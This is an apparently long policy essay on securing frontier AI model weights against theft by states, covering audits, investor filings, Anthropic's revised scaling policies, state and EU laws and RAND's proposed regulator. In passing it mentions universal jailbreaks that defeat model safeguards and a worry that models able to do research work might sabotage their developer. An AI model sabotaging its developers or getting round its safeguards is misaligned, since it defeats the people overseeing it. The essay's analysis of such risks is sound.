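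ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate confirms that the company has a working process for finding risks, deciding what to do about them and reviewing the results. The 2022 version lists 93 controls, and a company may leave some out if it explains why. The company also decides which parts of its operations the certificate covers and which risks it can accept. A developer could therefore correctly conclude, under its own criteria, that stopping a foreign intelligence service would cost too much, record the risk as accepted and keep its certificate.

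Neither audit requires anyone to attack the company as a state would. Companies often add a penetration test, in which hired hackers try to break in. Four testers working for three weeks would put in 12 person-weeks, while an operation in RAND's top class, with 1,000 people working for two years, would put in about 104,000. The testers also can't bribe an engineer, tamper with a chip on its way to the data centre or plant a spy on the staff.

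Even an honest and thorough audit may cover the wrong systems. Google held ISO 27001 certification for its cloud services while Linwei Ding was copying its chip designs. The certificate covered services that Google sold to customers, not the internal files Ding copied. An AI developer's certificate for its commercial service may also leave out the systems on which it trains its next model.

The company also chooses and pays its auditor. Anderson criticised this arrangement in the same 2001 paper, after governments stopped testing security products themselves and began licensing private laboratories that the vendors paid. He expected vendors to shop around for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions. Benjamin Edelman later found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known American issuer, were more than twice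 as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without one. Because TRUSTe's standards were lax, its seal appealed most to the sites that most needed to look respectable.

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are more demanding than that seal, and their audits catch careless handling of passwords and access rights. But buyers can't use them to judge protection against states, because a developer at SL2 and one at SL4 could both obtain them. RAND's list of controls for SL3 would give an auditor something more specific to check.

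### Investors as substitute buyers

Investors have more reason than customers to ask about theft, because they bear part of the private loss *L*. The law also helps them find out, by requiring American companies that sell shares to the public to describe the main risks to the investment. Rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 also require listed companies to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risks, and to report a material incident within four business days of deciding it is material.

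An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The test is therefore mainly about *L*, and a theft that endangered other people but hardly affected the company's prospects might not meet it. A company can't report a theft it hasn't noticed. When it does report one, it can leave out technical details if disclosing them would hamper its response, and it doesn't have to state its security level or budget.

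In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the SEC in October, Anthropic warns investors that hackers might gain access to information about its models and other intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company names states and state-sponsored groups among the possible attackers. It also warns that someone might get a job at Anthropic under a false identity, and that outsiders might pressure an employee to share secrets. Both are among the methods RAND expects a state to use.

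A frontier developer has told investors in a legal document that states may try to steal from it. But as CBS News describes them, the warnings wouldn't help an investor judge how likely a theft is or whether Anthropic is better protected than OpenAI. A company lists risks partly to defend itself against shareholders who later lose money, so it has reason to mention every danger but little reason to rank them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls such filings "mostly repetitious boilerplate". The regulator doesn't vouch for the contents either, as the cover of Anthropic's filing makes clear.

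Anthropic has the money to improve its security if investors want it to. At the end of June 2026 it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, though thezvi puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. In his reading of the filing, Anthropic plans to use AI models to build better ones and claims it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Investors who accept that plan have reason to dislike anything that slows research, but they would also lose a great deal if someone stole the models doing that research.

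CBS News reports that the company's value may exceed $1 trillion. If a quiet theft by a state would cost it 2 percent of $1 trillion, the same invented share as before, lowering the chance of theft by 30 percentage points would be worth $6 billion to shareholders. That is more than three times the figure for a $300 billion developer, but still less than the $10 billion the reduction would cost.

Some shareholders bear part of the external harm *E*. A pension fund that owns a small piece of every large company loses money when a stolen model helps someone attack a bank or a power company, so it would want Anthropic to spend more on security than a shareholder with no other investments would.

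But the fund couldn't force Anthropic to do so. After the share sale, a company belonging to the co-founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic will generally choose a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people its conduct affects. This duty allows them to spend money on protecting outsiders but doesn't specify how much, and under Delaware law the outsiders can't sue to enforce it.

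### Khanna's letters to five companies

Legislators can ask questions that customers and investors don't. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alexandra Alper reported for Reuters that he asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their models' weights, and asked how they defend against such theft. He wrote that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity.

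The companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters, and none is known to have published a reply to Khanna. He is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, but he couldn't compel them to answer because his party was in the minority when he wrote. Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks asked nine companies similar questions, according to Traders Union's *Senate Judiciary leaders press AI companies to tighten safeguards against Chinese espionage*. They also asked how each company would alert the government to a threat.

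Members of Congress have to ask by letter, which suggests that little information is available, even to people with access to classified briefings. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, said at a hearing of Khanna's committee that the United States could not safeguard its model weights if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them. Like most such statements, this was one expert's judgement and not the result of a test.

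Full answers would still be hard to interpret. A company that reports 40 attempted thefts may be a more attractive target than one that reports none, or it may have better detection. A description of its defences would be more useful, since an expert could compare it with RAND's security levels. But companies have a fair reason to keep that description confidential, because it would also help attackers. Confidential answers could inform legislators, but customers and investors would be no better able to judge security.

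### Customers who do pay for secrecy

Governments are an exception to the claim that nobody pays for security. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had spent 18 months building a service for American intelligence agencies that ran GPT-4 on a network cut off from the internet. Defence and intelligence customers want this kind of isolation and have the specialists to judge it. They can also inspect the buildings and vet the staff, which removes much of the information gap Akerlof described.

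But they mainly buy protection for their own secrets and for the copy of the model that they use. GPT-4's weights also existed outside that network, wherever OpenAI trained the model and served its other customers, and a thief would sensibly try there. Suppose a state has a 60 percent chance of stealing the weights from the ordinary systems and a 5 percent chance of stealing them from the isolated copy. If it tries both, its chance of success is 62 percent, so adding the isolated copy has made theft slightly more likely even though that copy is very well protected.

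Such work may still improve a developer's security in the longer run. The company or its cloud provider has to hire people with clearances, learn to update models without an internet connection and deal with inspectors who know how spies operate. Some of that experience would help it isolate its training systems later. Unlike the insurance company, a government also has a strong interest in protecting the original weights, because a rival state that steals them gets the model that the government's analysts and soldiers rely on. The government could therefore buy only from developers that protect their training systems.

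## Developers' voluntary security commitments and their revision

Customers can't inspect a developer's security, but the developer can announce its security commitments in advance so that the public can hold it to them. Leading companies have done this since 2023 in safety frameworks, published policies that set out the safeguards a model needs at each level of capability, including protection for its weights. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is a useful record of how a voluntary commitment fares as it becomes more expensive to keep.

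### The case for promising in advance

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, such as ASL-2 and ASL-3. Anthropic defines these levels itself, and unlike RAND's similarly named SL2 and SL3, they cover misuse by customers as well as theft.

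A company can accept an expensive rule more easily before it knows which product the rule will delay. Security staff who need time and money from other teams can then point out that the next launch depends on meeting the rule. Anthropic (2026), in its post announcing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, calls this a "forcing function". Anthropic also hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that governments would eventually turn such policies into law.

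In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of the security measures it planned for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Staff computers would run only approved software, employees would need a colleague's approval for temporary access to model weights, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders. The company also planned to sweep its offices for listening devices. It activated ASL-3 in May 2025, at what it describes as a reasonable cost. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such frameworks.

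This is Anthropic's account of its own success, and it is hard to tell how much of that success the policy caused. The companies were also under political pressure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) mentions that the policy helps the company meet commitments it made to the White House in 2023 and in an international agreement in 2024. A company that cared only about its own losses would also have adopted many of the ASL-3 measures, since a rule against unapproved software stops ordinary criminals too. Still, a deadline tied to a product launch probably led Anthropic to adopt some of them sooner.

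### What ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic designed the ASL-3 security standard to stop most attackers who aren't working for a state. ailabwatch, a newsletter that follows AI companies' safety policies, quotes Anthropic's exceptions, which include state-sponsored programmes "that specifically target us" and about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic could therefore comply fully with ASL-3 and still expect an attack by a leading state to succeed.

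Protection against states was supposed to come with ASL-4. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required at least ASL-4 security for any model that could dramatically speed up AI development. Anthropic also expected to require it for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. But it put off defining ASL-4, and replaced the system before doing so.

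Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. It took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3. Among insiders, the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded every sophisticated insider and every insider working for a state. According to ailabwatch, the exclusion covers employees who can request access to the systems that process the weights. It would probably also cover an engineer in Linwei Ding's position, whose job entitled him to open the files he copied.

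Anthropic called the revision minor and gave its reasons in the changelog. The biological threat it was concerned about involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought they were more likely to gain that access through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that defeats a model's safeguards in general, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so in its view those employees added little to the risk. ASL-3 security also applied to models able to do a junior researcher's job, but the main worry with those models was that they would sabotage the company themselves.

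ailabwatch reads the change differently. It presumes that Anthropic added the exception at the last minute because it had to meet the standard and couldn't meet the old one. It also points out that many outsiders can hack an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its insiders can't stop those outsiders either.

Anthropic doesn't mention cost or competitors in the changelog, and ailabwatch is inferring a motive from the timing. But Anthropic's reasons would have applied equally in October 2024, when it set out which attackers ASL-3 should stop, so they don't explain why it changed its mind in the month the standard came into force. They also don't account for the harm a single employee could do by publishing the weights. This would give large numbers of people a model without safeguards, and Anthropic couldn't fix that as it can fix a jailbreak. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders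 as well as crime syndicates, so in this respect ASL-3 now requires less than SL3.

### Version 3.0 and the promise to stop

Anthropic withdrew the original promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry in separate columns. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

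The columns differ most for models that could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams. In the industry column, Anthropic asks developers for a strong argument that even people backed by leading states couldn't use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. It thinks this would probably take security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". In its own column, Anthropic names no security level for these models. It promises ambitious security research, close monitoring of its internal AI work, and published reports on both.

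Even SL4 may be too low for that aim. RAND designed SL4 to stop a state's standard operations, but a state would give top priority to stealing a model that automates AI research. Anthropic keeps some flexibility by making the required level depend on the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime. Developers wouldn't have to treat a country that had joined such a regime as a threat, though they would have to trust that it had joined in good faith.

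Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, so passing one did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. Politics had shifted from safety towards competitiveness and growth. And the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, which Anthropic illustrates by quoting RAND's 2024 statement that SL5 was not yet possible.

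That quotation explains less than it seems to. In May 2025, after RAND's report came out, Anthropic still wrote that its required safeguards, which by then included protection against theft by states, were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". The new industry column specifies SL4, which RAND did not call impossible.

Competition explains more of the change, as Anthropic acknowledges. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. But it adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic dropped the promise because it expected a conflict with less careful rivals, not because keeping the promise had already made it lose its position.

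### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Anthropic's old policy took some account of what other developers did, although Anthropic describes it as ignoring them. ailabwatch quotes a clause that applied if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards." To do so, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and invest significantly in pressing the US government to act.

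Before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar clauses in the frameworks that ailabwatch reviewed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed it to adjust its safeguards if it could rigorously confirm that a rival had released a comparably dangerous model without them. The change could not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI had to admit it publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. DeepMind set no such conditions, writing that its adoption of its own measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

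The two companies' security goals were also modest or vague. DeepMind's levels, which it stressed were only recommendations, ranged from roughly SL2 to SL4, with SL4 reserved for AI that had largely replaced humans in AI research. OpenAI defined a "High" security standard without saying which attackers it should stop, and ailabwatch guessed from its wording that it amounted to SL2 or slightly better. OpenAI had left its stricter "Critical" standard for later. One trigger for that standard was AI that could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months, but a thief would have had good reason to want the model before it reached that point.

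Even a loosely worded framework can affect what a developer does. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra when it couldn't rule out the "Critical" level for the model, though the Hugging Face break-in had given it another reason to be careful.

Anthropic's previous policy required it to have the safeguards by default, with an exception if a rival was careless. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay a model for safety in only two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has a significant lead, and the promise ends when the lead does. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and it promises to match them. If a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so,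 but it won't necessarily delay its model in the meantime.

Neither promise covers a close race with one careless rival, which is when competition makes it hardest to invest in security. The second promise is a sensible answer to a coordination problem because it commits Anthropic to be safe if the others are. But it requires strong evidence about rivals, and ailabwatch notes that a company can't easily prove its security level even if it wants to.

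In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might also pause where neither promise applies. In the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases to make its models safer. Anthropic presents this as a clarification, and it leaves the company's obligations unchanged.

### Security goals with dates

Anthropic has replaced its old if-then rules with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. The goals aren't binding, but the company grades its progress in public. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a summary by the research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic says falling short would "reflect poorly". The table lists the goals most relevant to security, with their status on 19 October 2026.

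| Goal | Target date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| List what research under extreme security would need, with preliminary costs and timelines | 15 May 2026, later moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", by Anthropic's own assessment |
| Build a prototype that checks which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved, by Anthropic's own assessment |
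| Keep central records of critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Make most of a long list of security improvements across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open |

The project most relevant to state attackers is the one on research under extreme security, in which Anthropic tries out isolated networks of the kind that the draft SL5 standard requires. According to *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of earlier versions, the company postponed this work in May and moved the staff and money to the general improvements in the last row of the table, because it thought those improvements would do more for safety. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

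That choice was defensible because the general improvements help against far more attackers. But when the two kinds of work competed for the same resources, the work aimed at the strongest states was postponed.

By October Anthropic was more optimistic. It had built prototype environments to measure how much strict isolation would reduce productivity, had begun to introduce some of the necessary controls, and planned to run finished models in isolated environments soon. This fits RAND's finding that securing finished models is much easier than securing research. However, the original goal included physical security, which Anthropic acknowledges it did not focus on. The update also gives no figure for lost productivity, which would largely settle how much a secure developer loses to its rivals.

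The other project mainly protects against tampering. If someone secretly altered a model's weights, the prototype would help Anthropic notice that outputs no longer came from the correct weights, but a thief could still copy them. In February Anthropic had also listed continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles as a possible project, along with a system in which nobody, including its own researchers, worked directly with the raw weights. Both would make an attack by a state harder. The company didn't choose either as a Roadmap project, though it may be pursuing them elsewhere.

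The dates are a more serious problem. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the broadest security goal isn't due until July. If both dates prove right, Anthropic could have a model that it thinks the industry should protect at SL4 before it has finished improving its ordinary defences.

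### Risk Reports

Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In its 186-page August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security content, finds that AI hacking ability led to more of the changes than anything else, including those to the appendix on weight security. But the policy has no threshold for hacking ability, so a model could become good enough at hacking to interest intelligence services without triggering a recommendation for stronger protection of its weights.

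The report also disclosed that Anthropic had overlooked a gap in its misuse filters for eleven months. A company that wanted only good publicity would have left that out, so the disclosure makes the rest of the report somewhat more believable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because Anthropic revealed a lot that it didn't have to.

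Outside checks on weight security are still limited. Anthropic must commission a full external review only if a report both covers models that could dramatically accelerate research and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. Its board-level trust can also ask for a review. The reviewers must be experts in testing AI models for dangerous abilities, which is a different skill from knowing how a foreign intelligence service breaks into a company. However, Version 3.4 lets Anthropic assign sections to different specialists, so someone with that knowledge could review the security section.

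Security can also reduce accountability. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to read the unredacted reports. Version 3.4 instead requires Anthropic to show them to at least 200 employees, because some of the information is too sensitive for a growing company to share more widely. That makes a leak less likely, but fewer people can notice if the public version is misleading.

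### Was the old promise workable?

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, argued for the new policy. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he believes that specific commitments were a mistake and that ambitious goals are better. He thinks the new version still pushes the company to reduce risks, provides a place to try out safety practices and helps build agreement about the dangers.

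thezvi gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly instead of quietly breaking the policy later. But he argues that people made important decisions in reliance on the old promises, and that breaking them will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. In a second post on the details, thezvi objects that Anthropic can now release a model whenever its own argument for safety convinces it. The old levels were useful to outsiders because they tied the company's hands, or at least forced it to admit when it hadn't done what it said.

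Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wants Anthropic to face consequences for breaking its promise, even though he thinks the promise was bad. In a comment that thezvi quotes, he calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" given what Anthropic is trying to do, and says the company should never have published it.

That qualification matters because Anthropic could always have kept the promise by not training the dangerous model, as its original policy required. The promise was unworkable only for a company that also intended to stay at the frontier whatever its rivals did, and Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had rivals. It had since learned that tests are ambiguous and governments are slow, but neither discovery made it harder to protect the weights. Meanwhile, its models had come closer to the thresholds at which keeping the promise would have become burdensome.

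Competitive pressure led Anthropic to drop its commitment to protect models against state attackers before it took effect, although the company was more honest about this than it had to be. It kept its ASL-3 commitment, apart from the exception for insiders, because it could afford to do so alone, whereas protecting models against states would have cost much more.

The new version's one real advantage is that it comes close to what ailabwatch had earlier urged companies to do: state what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors, and say openly when they fall short. Anthropic's two columns amount to a written statement that its most capable future models will probably need SL4 and that it won't promise SL4 on its own. This is unusually direct evidence that competition holds security back, though a company that simply didn't want to pay for SL4 would also have reason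 to blame its rivals.

thezvi cites a test from the policy analyst Peter Wildeford. If Anthropic doesn't meet the standards it recommends to everyone else, at least while it is ahead, then its experiment in governing itself has largely failed. The policy does require Risk Reports to discuss, where relevant, whether Anthropic believes it meets those standards. For weight security, though, outsiders would mostly have to rely on the company's own judgement.

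## Mandatory security standards

Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect its most capable future models to roughly SL4, but it won't commit to doing so unilaterally. A law could require this of every developer at once. Its effect would depend on what it requires, whom it covers and whether anyone checks compliance. The laws passed so far require much less than SL4.

### What a common rule changes

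A binding rule requires a developer to buy security even when it can't recover the cost. A law requiring the $1 billion programme from the earlier example would leave society almost $3 billion better off, although the developer would lose money.

A law can also require too much security. If SL5 cost $16 billion a year and a theft would do $22 billion of harm in total, a law requiring SL5 would cost society about $12 billion a year more than it saved. Regulators therefore need at least a rough estimate of the harm, and they would have to rely on the same guesses as everyone else.

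Mandatory security standards make the race between developers easier to deal with. If every serious competitor has to accept the same delay, none of them loses customers to a faster rival. Mitch and colleagues add that this works only if each company trusts that its peers face the same standards.

That trust depends on enforcement. In the two-developer game, a penalty above 1 unit was enough to stop a developer from dropping its security while its rival stayed secure. This threshold applies to the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the fine has to be more than 4 units.

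The rule also has to cover every developer near the frontier. In the example with three equally good developers, exempting one would raise a state's chance of stealing a model from 27 to 68 percent.

NERC, the American electricity industry's reliability body, ran a voluntary scheme for years, but some companies didn't fully follow the standards. NERC then asked Congress for the power to penalise them and got it in 2005. Mitch and colleagues cite this as an example of voluntary standards failing for lack of legal authority.

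### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOPs, basic arithmetic steps). These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders.

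The law doesn't mention foreign states or set a minimum level of security. A developer could write that its defences would probably not stop a foreign intelligence service and still comply, as long as it did what it had promised.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. But a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that discovered a quiet theft by a foreign state might not have to report it under this law. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about 11 minutes of revenue for a developer with sales of $4 billion a month.

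New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, is similar. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that both states require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents, and its fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The legislature originally passed fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations.

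Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups it with the other two as a transparency bill. Audits would make it harder for a company to publish a plan and ignore it, but an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own plan can't tell the public whether the plan would stop a state attacker.

These laws may encourage companies to promise less. A developer that promises SL4 but reaches SL3 has broken its promise, while one that promises SL2 and delivers it has not. Without a legal minimum, a cautious lawyer would advise making the lower promise.

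### The European Union's duty to protect

The EU AI Act goes further than the state laws by requiring developers to secure their models as well as describe how they do so. This requirement covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. Developers must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the Act doesn't specify which attackers "adequate" security must withstand.

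The security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to set a security goal naming the attackers they intend to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. Recommended measures include a register of every place where model weights are stored, strong encryption, background checks and independent security reviews. Companies can use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

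Anthropic has told investors that states may try to steal from it, so a regulator could use the phrase about expected attackers to argue that the company's security goal must cover states. But the Code doesn't specify how strong a state operation the company has to withstand. A developer could name states in its goal and plan only for their less ambitious attempts.

The Code exempts a model once someone has published the weights of a more capable one. Open-weight models catch up quickly, so the duty may last only a few months for each model. The exemption is sensible if stolen weights do little harm by then, and it concentrates security on the newest models, which a state would most want to steal.

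Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. Signatories send their safety frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

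For the developer with sales of $48 billion a year, a 3 percent fine would be $1.44 billion. That would make the $1 billion programme worthwhile if the developer was almost certain to get caught without it. But the fine is far below the $16 billion a year that SL5 might cost, so the threat of losing access to the European market would have to provide the rest of the incentive.

None of these laws explicitly requires a developer to withstand a top-priority operation by a leading state. The three US state laws mainly require developers to disclose their plans and follow them. The EU requires actual protection but doesn't specify how much of it must work against state attackers.

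### RAND's proposed regime

Mitch and colleagues describe a hypothetical, stricter American regime called SAFE-AI. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now tests models by agreement with developers. Under SAFE-AI, Congress would make it a regulator. The president would appoint, and the Senate confirm, a five-member board to oversee its main decisions.

Developers would register their models and report how much computing power they used to train them. Developers using more than 10²⁶ FLOPs would face the strictest rules. Those using between 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOPs would have to meet baseline standards and undergo yearly audits, and those using less would certify their own compliance. Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, since better algorithms can produce a capable model with less of it.

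The baseline would prescribe specific controls, roughly those of SL3. For the riskiest models, the regulator would add standards that specify a result, such as preventing sophisticated state attackers from copying the weights, and let the developer choose how to achieve it. RAND expects these standards to correspond to SL3 and SL4. SAFE-AI therefore isn't designed to achieve SL5. RAND would ask for SL5 only from developers whose models handle secret government data, under a separate scheme for federal use.

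Developers would have to report serious security incidents within 72 hours, including data thefts that had caused no harm. Inspectors would visit sites, interview staff and check whether developers were following their security plans. Hackers from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), who already test defence contractors for free, would try to break into developers' systems. Employees could report violations confidentially.

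A developer that failed an inspection would normally get a deadline first, such as 30 days for a critical failure or 90 days for a moderate one. If it missed the deadline, the fines would depend on the violation:

| Violation | Example | Illustrative fine |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Late incident report | $100,000 to $500,000 |
| Significant | Repeated failure to put core controls in place | $500,000 to $10 million |
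| Critical | Systemic failure or wilful negligence | $10 million or more, plus perhaps $5 million a day |

RAND suggests capping total fines at a fixed share of annual revenue, for example 2 percent. For a developer with sales of $48 billion, the cap would be $960 million, which the daily fines would reach after 190 days. A company that found SL4 very expensive might prefer to pay the fines. The regulator's stronger threat is to stop the training or deployment of a frontier model until the developer fixes the problem.

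### How RAND rates the options

Mitch and colleagues compare this regime with three alternatives. Under the first, the government would approve developers for federal use if they met security standards. Under the second, an industry body would certify companies that volunteered. Under the third, companies would regulate themselves with some government help.

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
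|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

Mandatory standards would probably achieve more than voluntary schemes or industry self-regulation because developers can't opt out. A voluntary scheme has to keep its standards low enough that companies will join, and an industry body has trouble punishing its members unless the government gives it the power to. However, companies that write the rules may follow them more willingly and may know better which controls are worth the money.

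These ratings are judgements about how the options should work. RAND studied security rules in other American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, but found too little public data to say firmly which approaches produce the best security. Few of its interviewees were working at AI companies. The case for government enforcement therefore rests on its effect on incentives, without much evidence that regulated companies are harder to break into.

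### From the White House accord to Amodei's principles

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the accord as a commitment by the companies to police themselves.

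An outside auditor could examine the security of model weights. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it gives a developer little assurance that a rival will accept months of delay for security. It may still be useful if every developer admits the same kind of auditor and governments later make the arrangement mandatory.

Anthropic had already proposed a binding law in June that would require large developers to maintain a security programme "robust to external and insider threats" across their whole development environment, and to test it regularly (Anthropic, 2026). Developers would have to describe the programme to the public in general terms and to a government agency in detail on request. Any theft of a covered model's weights would count as a critical incident, even if nobody was hurt, which would close the gap in California's law.

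Anthropic recognises that sophisticated states want the weights, but its proposal doesn't specify which state operations a developer must be able to stop. The enforcement provisions are also weaker for security than for testing. Anthropic lists fines for failing to evaluate models, publish a framework or report incidents, and for misleading statements, but not for poor security. The agency could seek to block a model over missing or inadequate risk assessments, or over the danger of the model as deployed, which might not include the danger of theft.

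In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed broader principles for legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving their successors without human control, and the pace of frontier development. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that companies would have to assess security risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally.

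The principle on pace is the most relevant to protecting model weights. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that, under this principle, models above a certain capability would have to meet safety and security standards matched to that capability, and authorities could stop training or deployment if they didn't. This is better than a rule that applies only at release, because a state can steal a model as soon as training has produced something useful.

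Amodei calls this an early outline. Legislators would still have to decide what level of security each capability requires, and that decision would determine whether developers had to prepare for attacks by leading states.

### Compliance on paper

Critics worry that companies would satisfy the regulator without becoming much harder to attack. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic already has a Frontier Compliance Framework written for SB 53, but treats a separate document, its Responsible Scaling Policy, as its real policy.

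Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for this, since a legal document and a voluntary policy serve different purposes. But the example shows that a legal duty to publish a framework reveals little about a company's ambitions. Mitch and colleagues also warn of a "checklist mentality", in which companies do the minimum. In the payment card industry, some of the scanning tools used to check compliance missed known weaknesses, and companies with serious flaws still received certificates.

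Standards based on results partly address this problem, because a company can't meet them just by ticking off controls. But they need a realistic test. NSA testers would be much closer in skill to a state attacker than commercial auditors are, and the regulator could order the company to fix whatever the testers found. Passing such a test still wouldn't prove that a company could withstand an operation that a state had made a top priority.

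### Small companies and foreign rivals

Strict rules could also protect the largest developers from competition. A $1 billion programme costs 2 percent of annual sales for a developer selling $48 billion a year, but half for one selling $2 billion. In Tsoy's economic model, minimum safety rules raise investment, but strict ones reduce profits and could drive a model provider out of the market. His model leaves out theft, but security costs could have the same effect.

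The usual response to concerns about burdening small companies is to exempt them. Anthropic's June proposal would cover only developers that exceed 10²⁵ FLOPs and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. This would exempt most start-ups, but a small company with an excellent model would become the easiest target. A threshold based on capability, which Anthropic suggests might be needed later, would cover that company but make it pay for security it can barely afford.

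American rules also don't bind developers in China. Mathur estimates that Chinese developers are generally six to twelve months behind. In November, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. A single six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead. If strict security permanently slowed American research by a third, and Chinese developers kept their current pace, a six-month lead would disappear in about 18 months.

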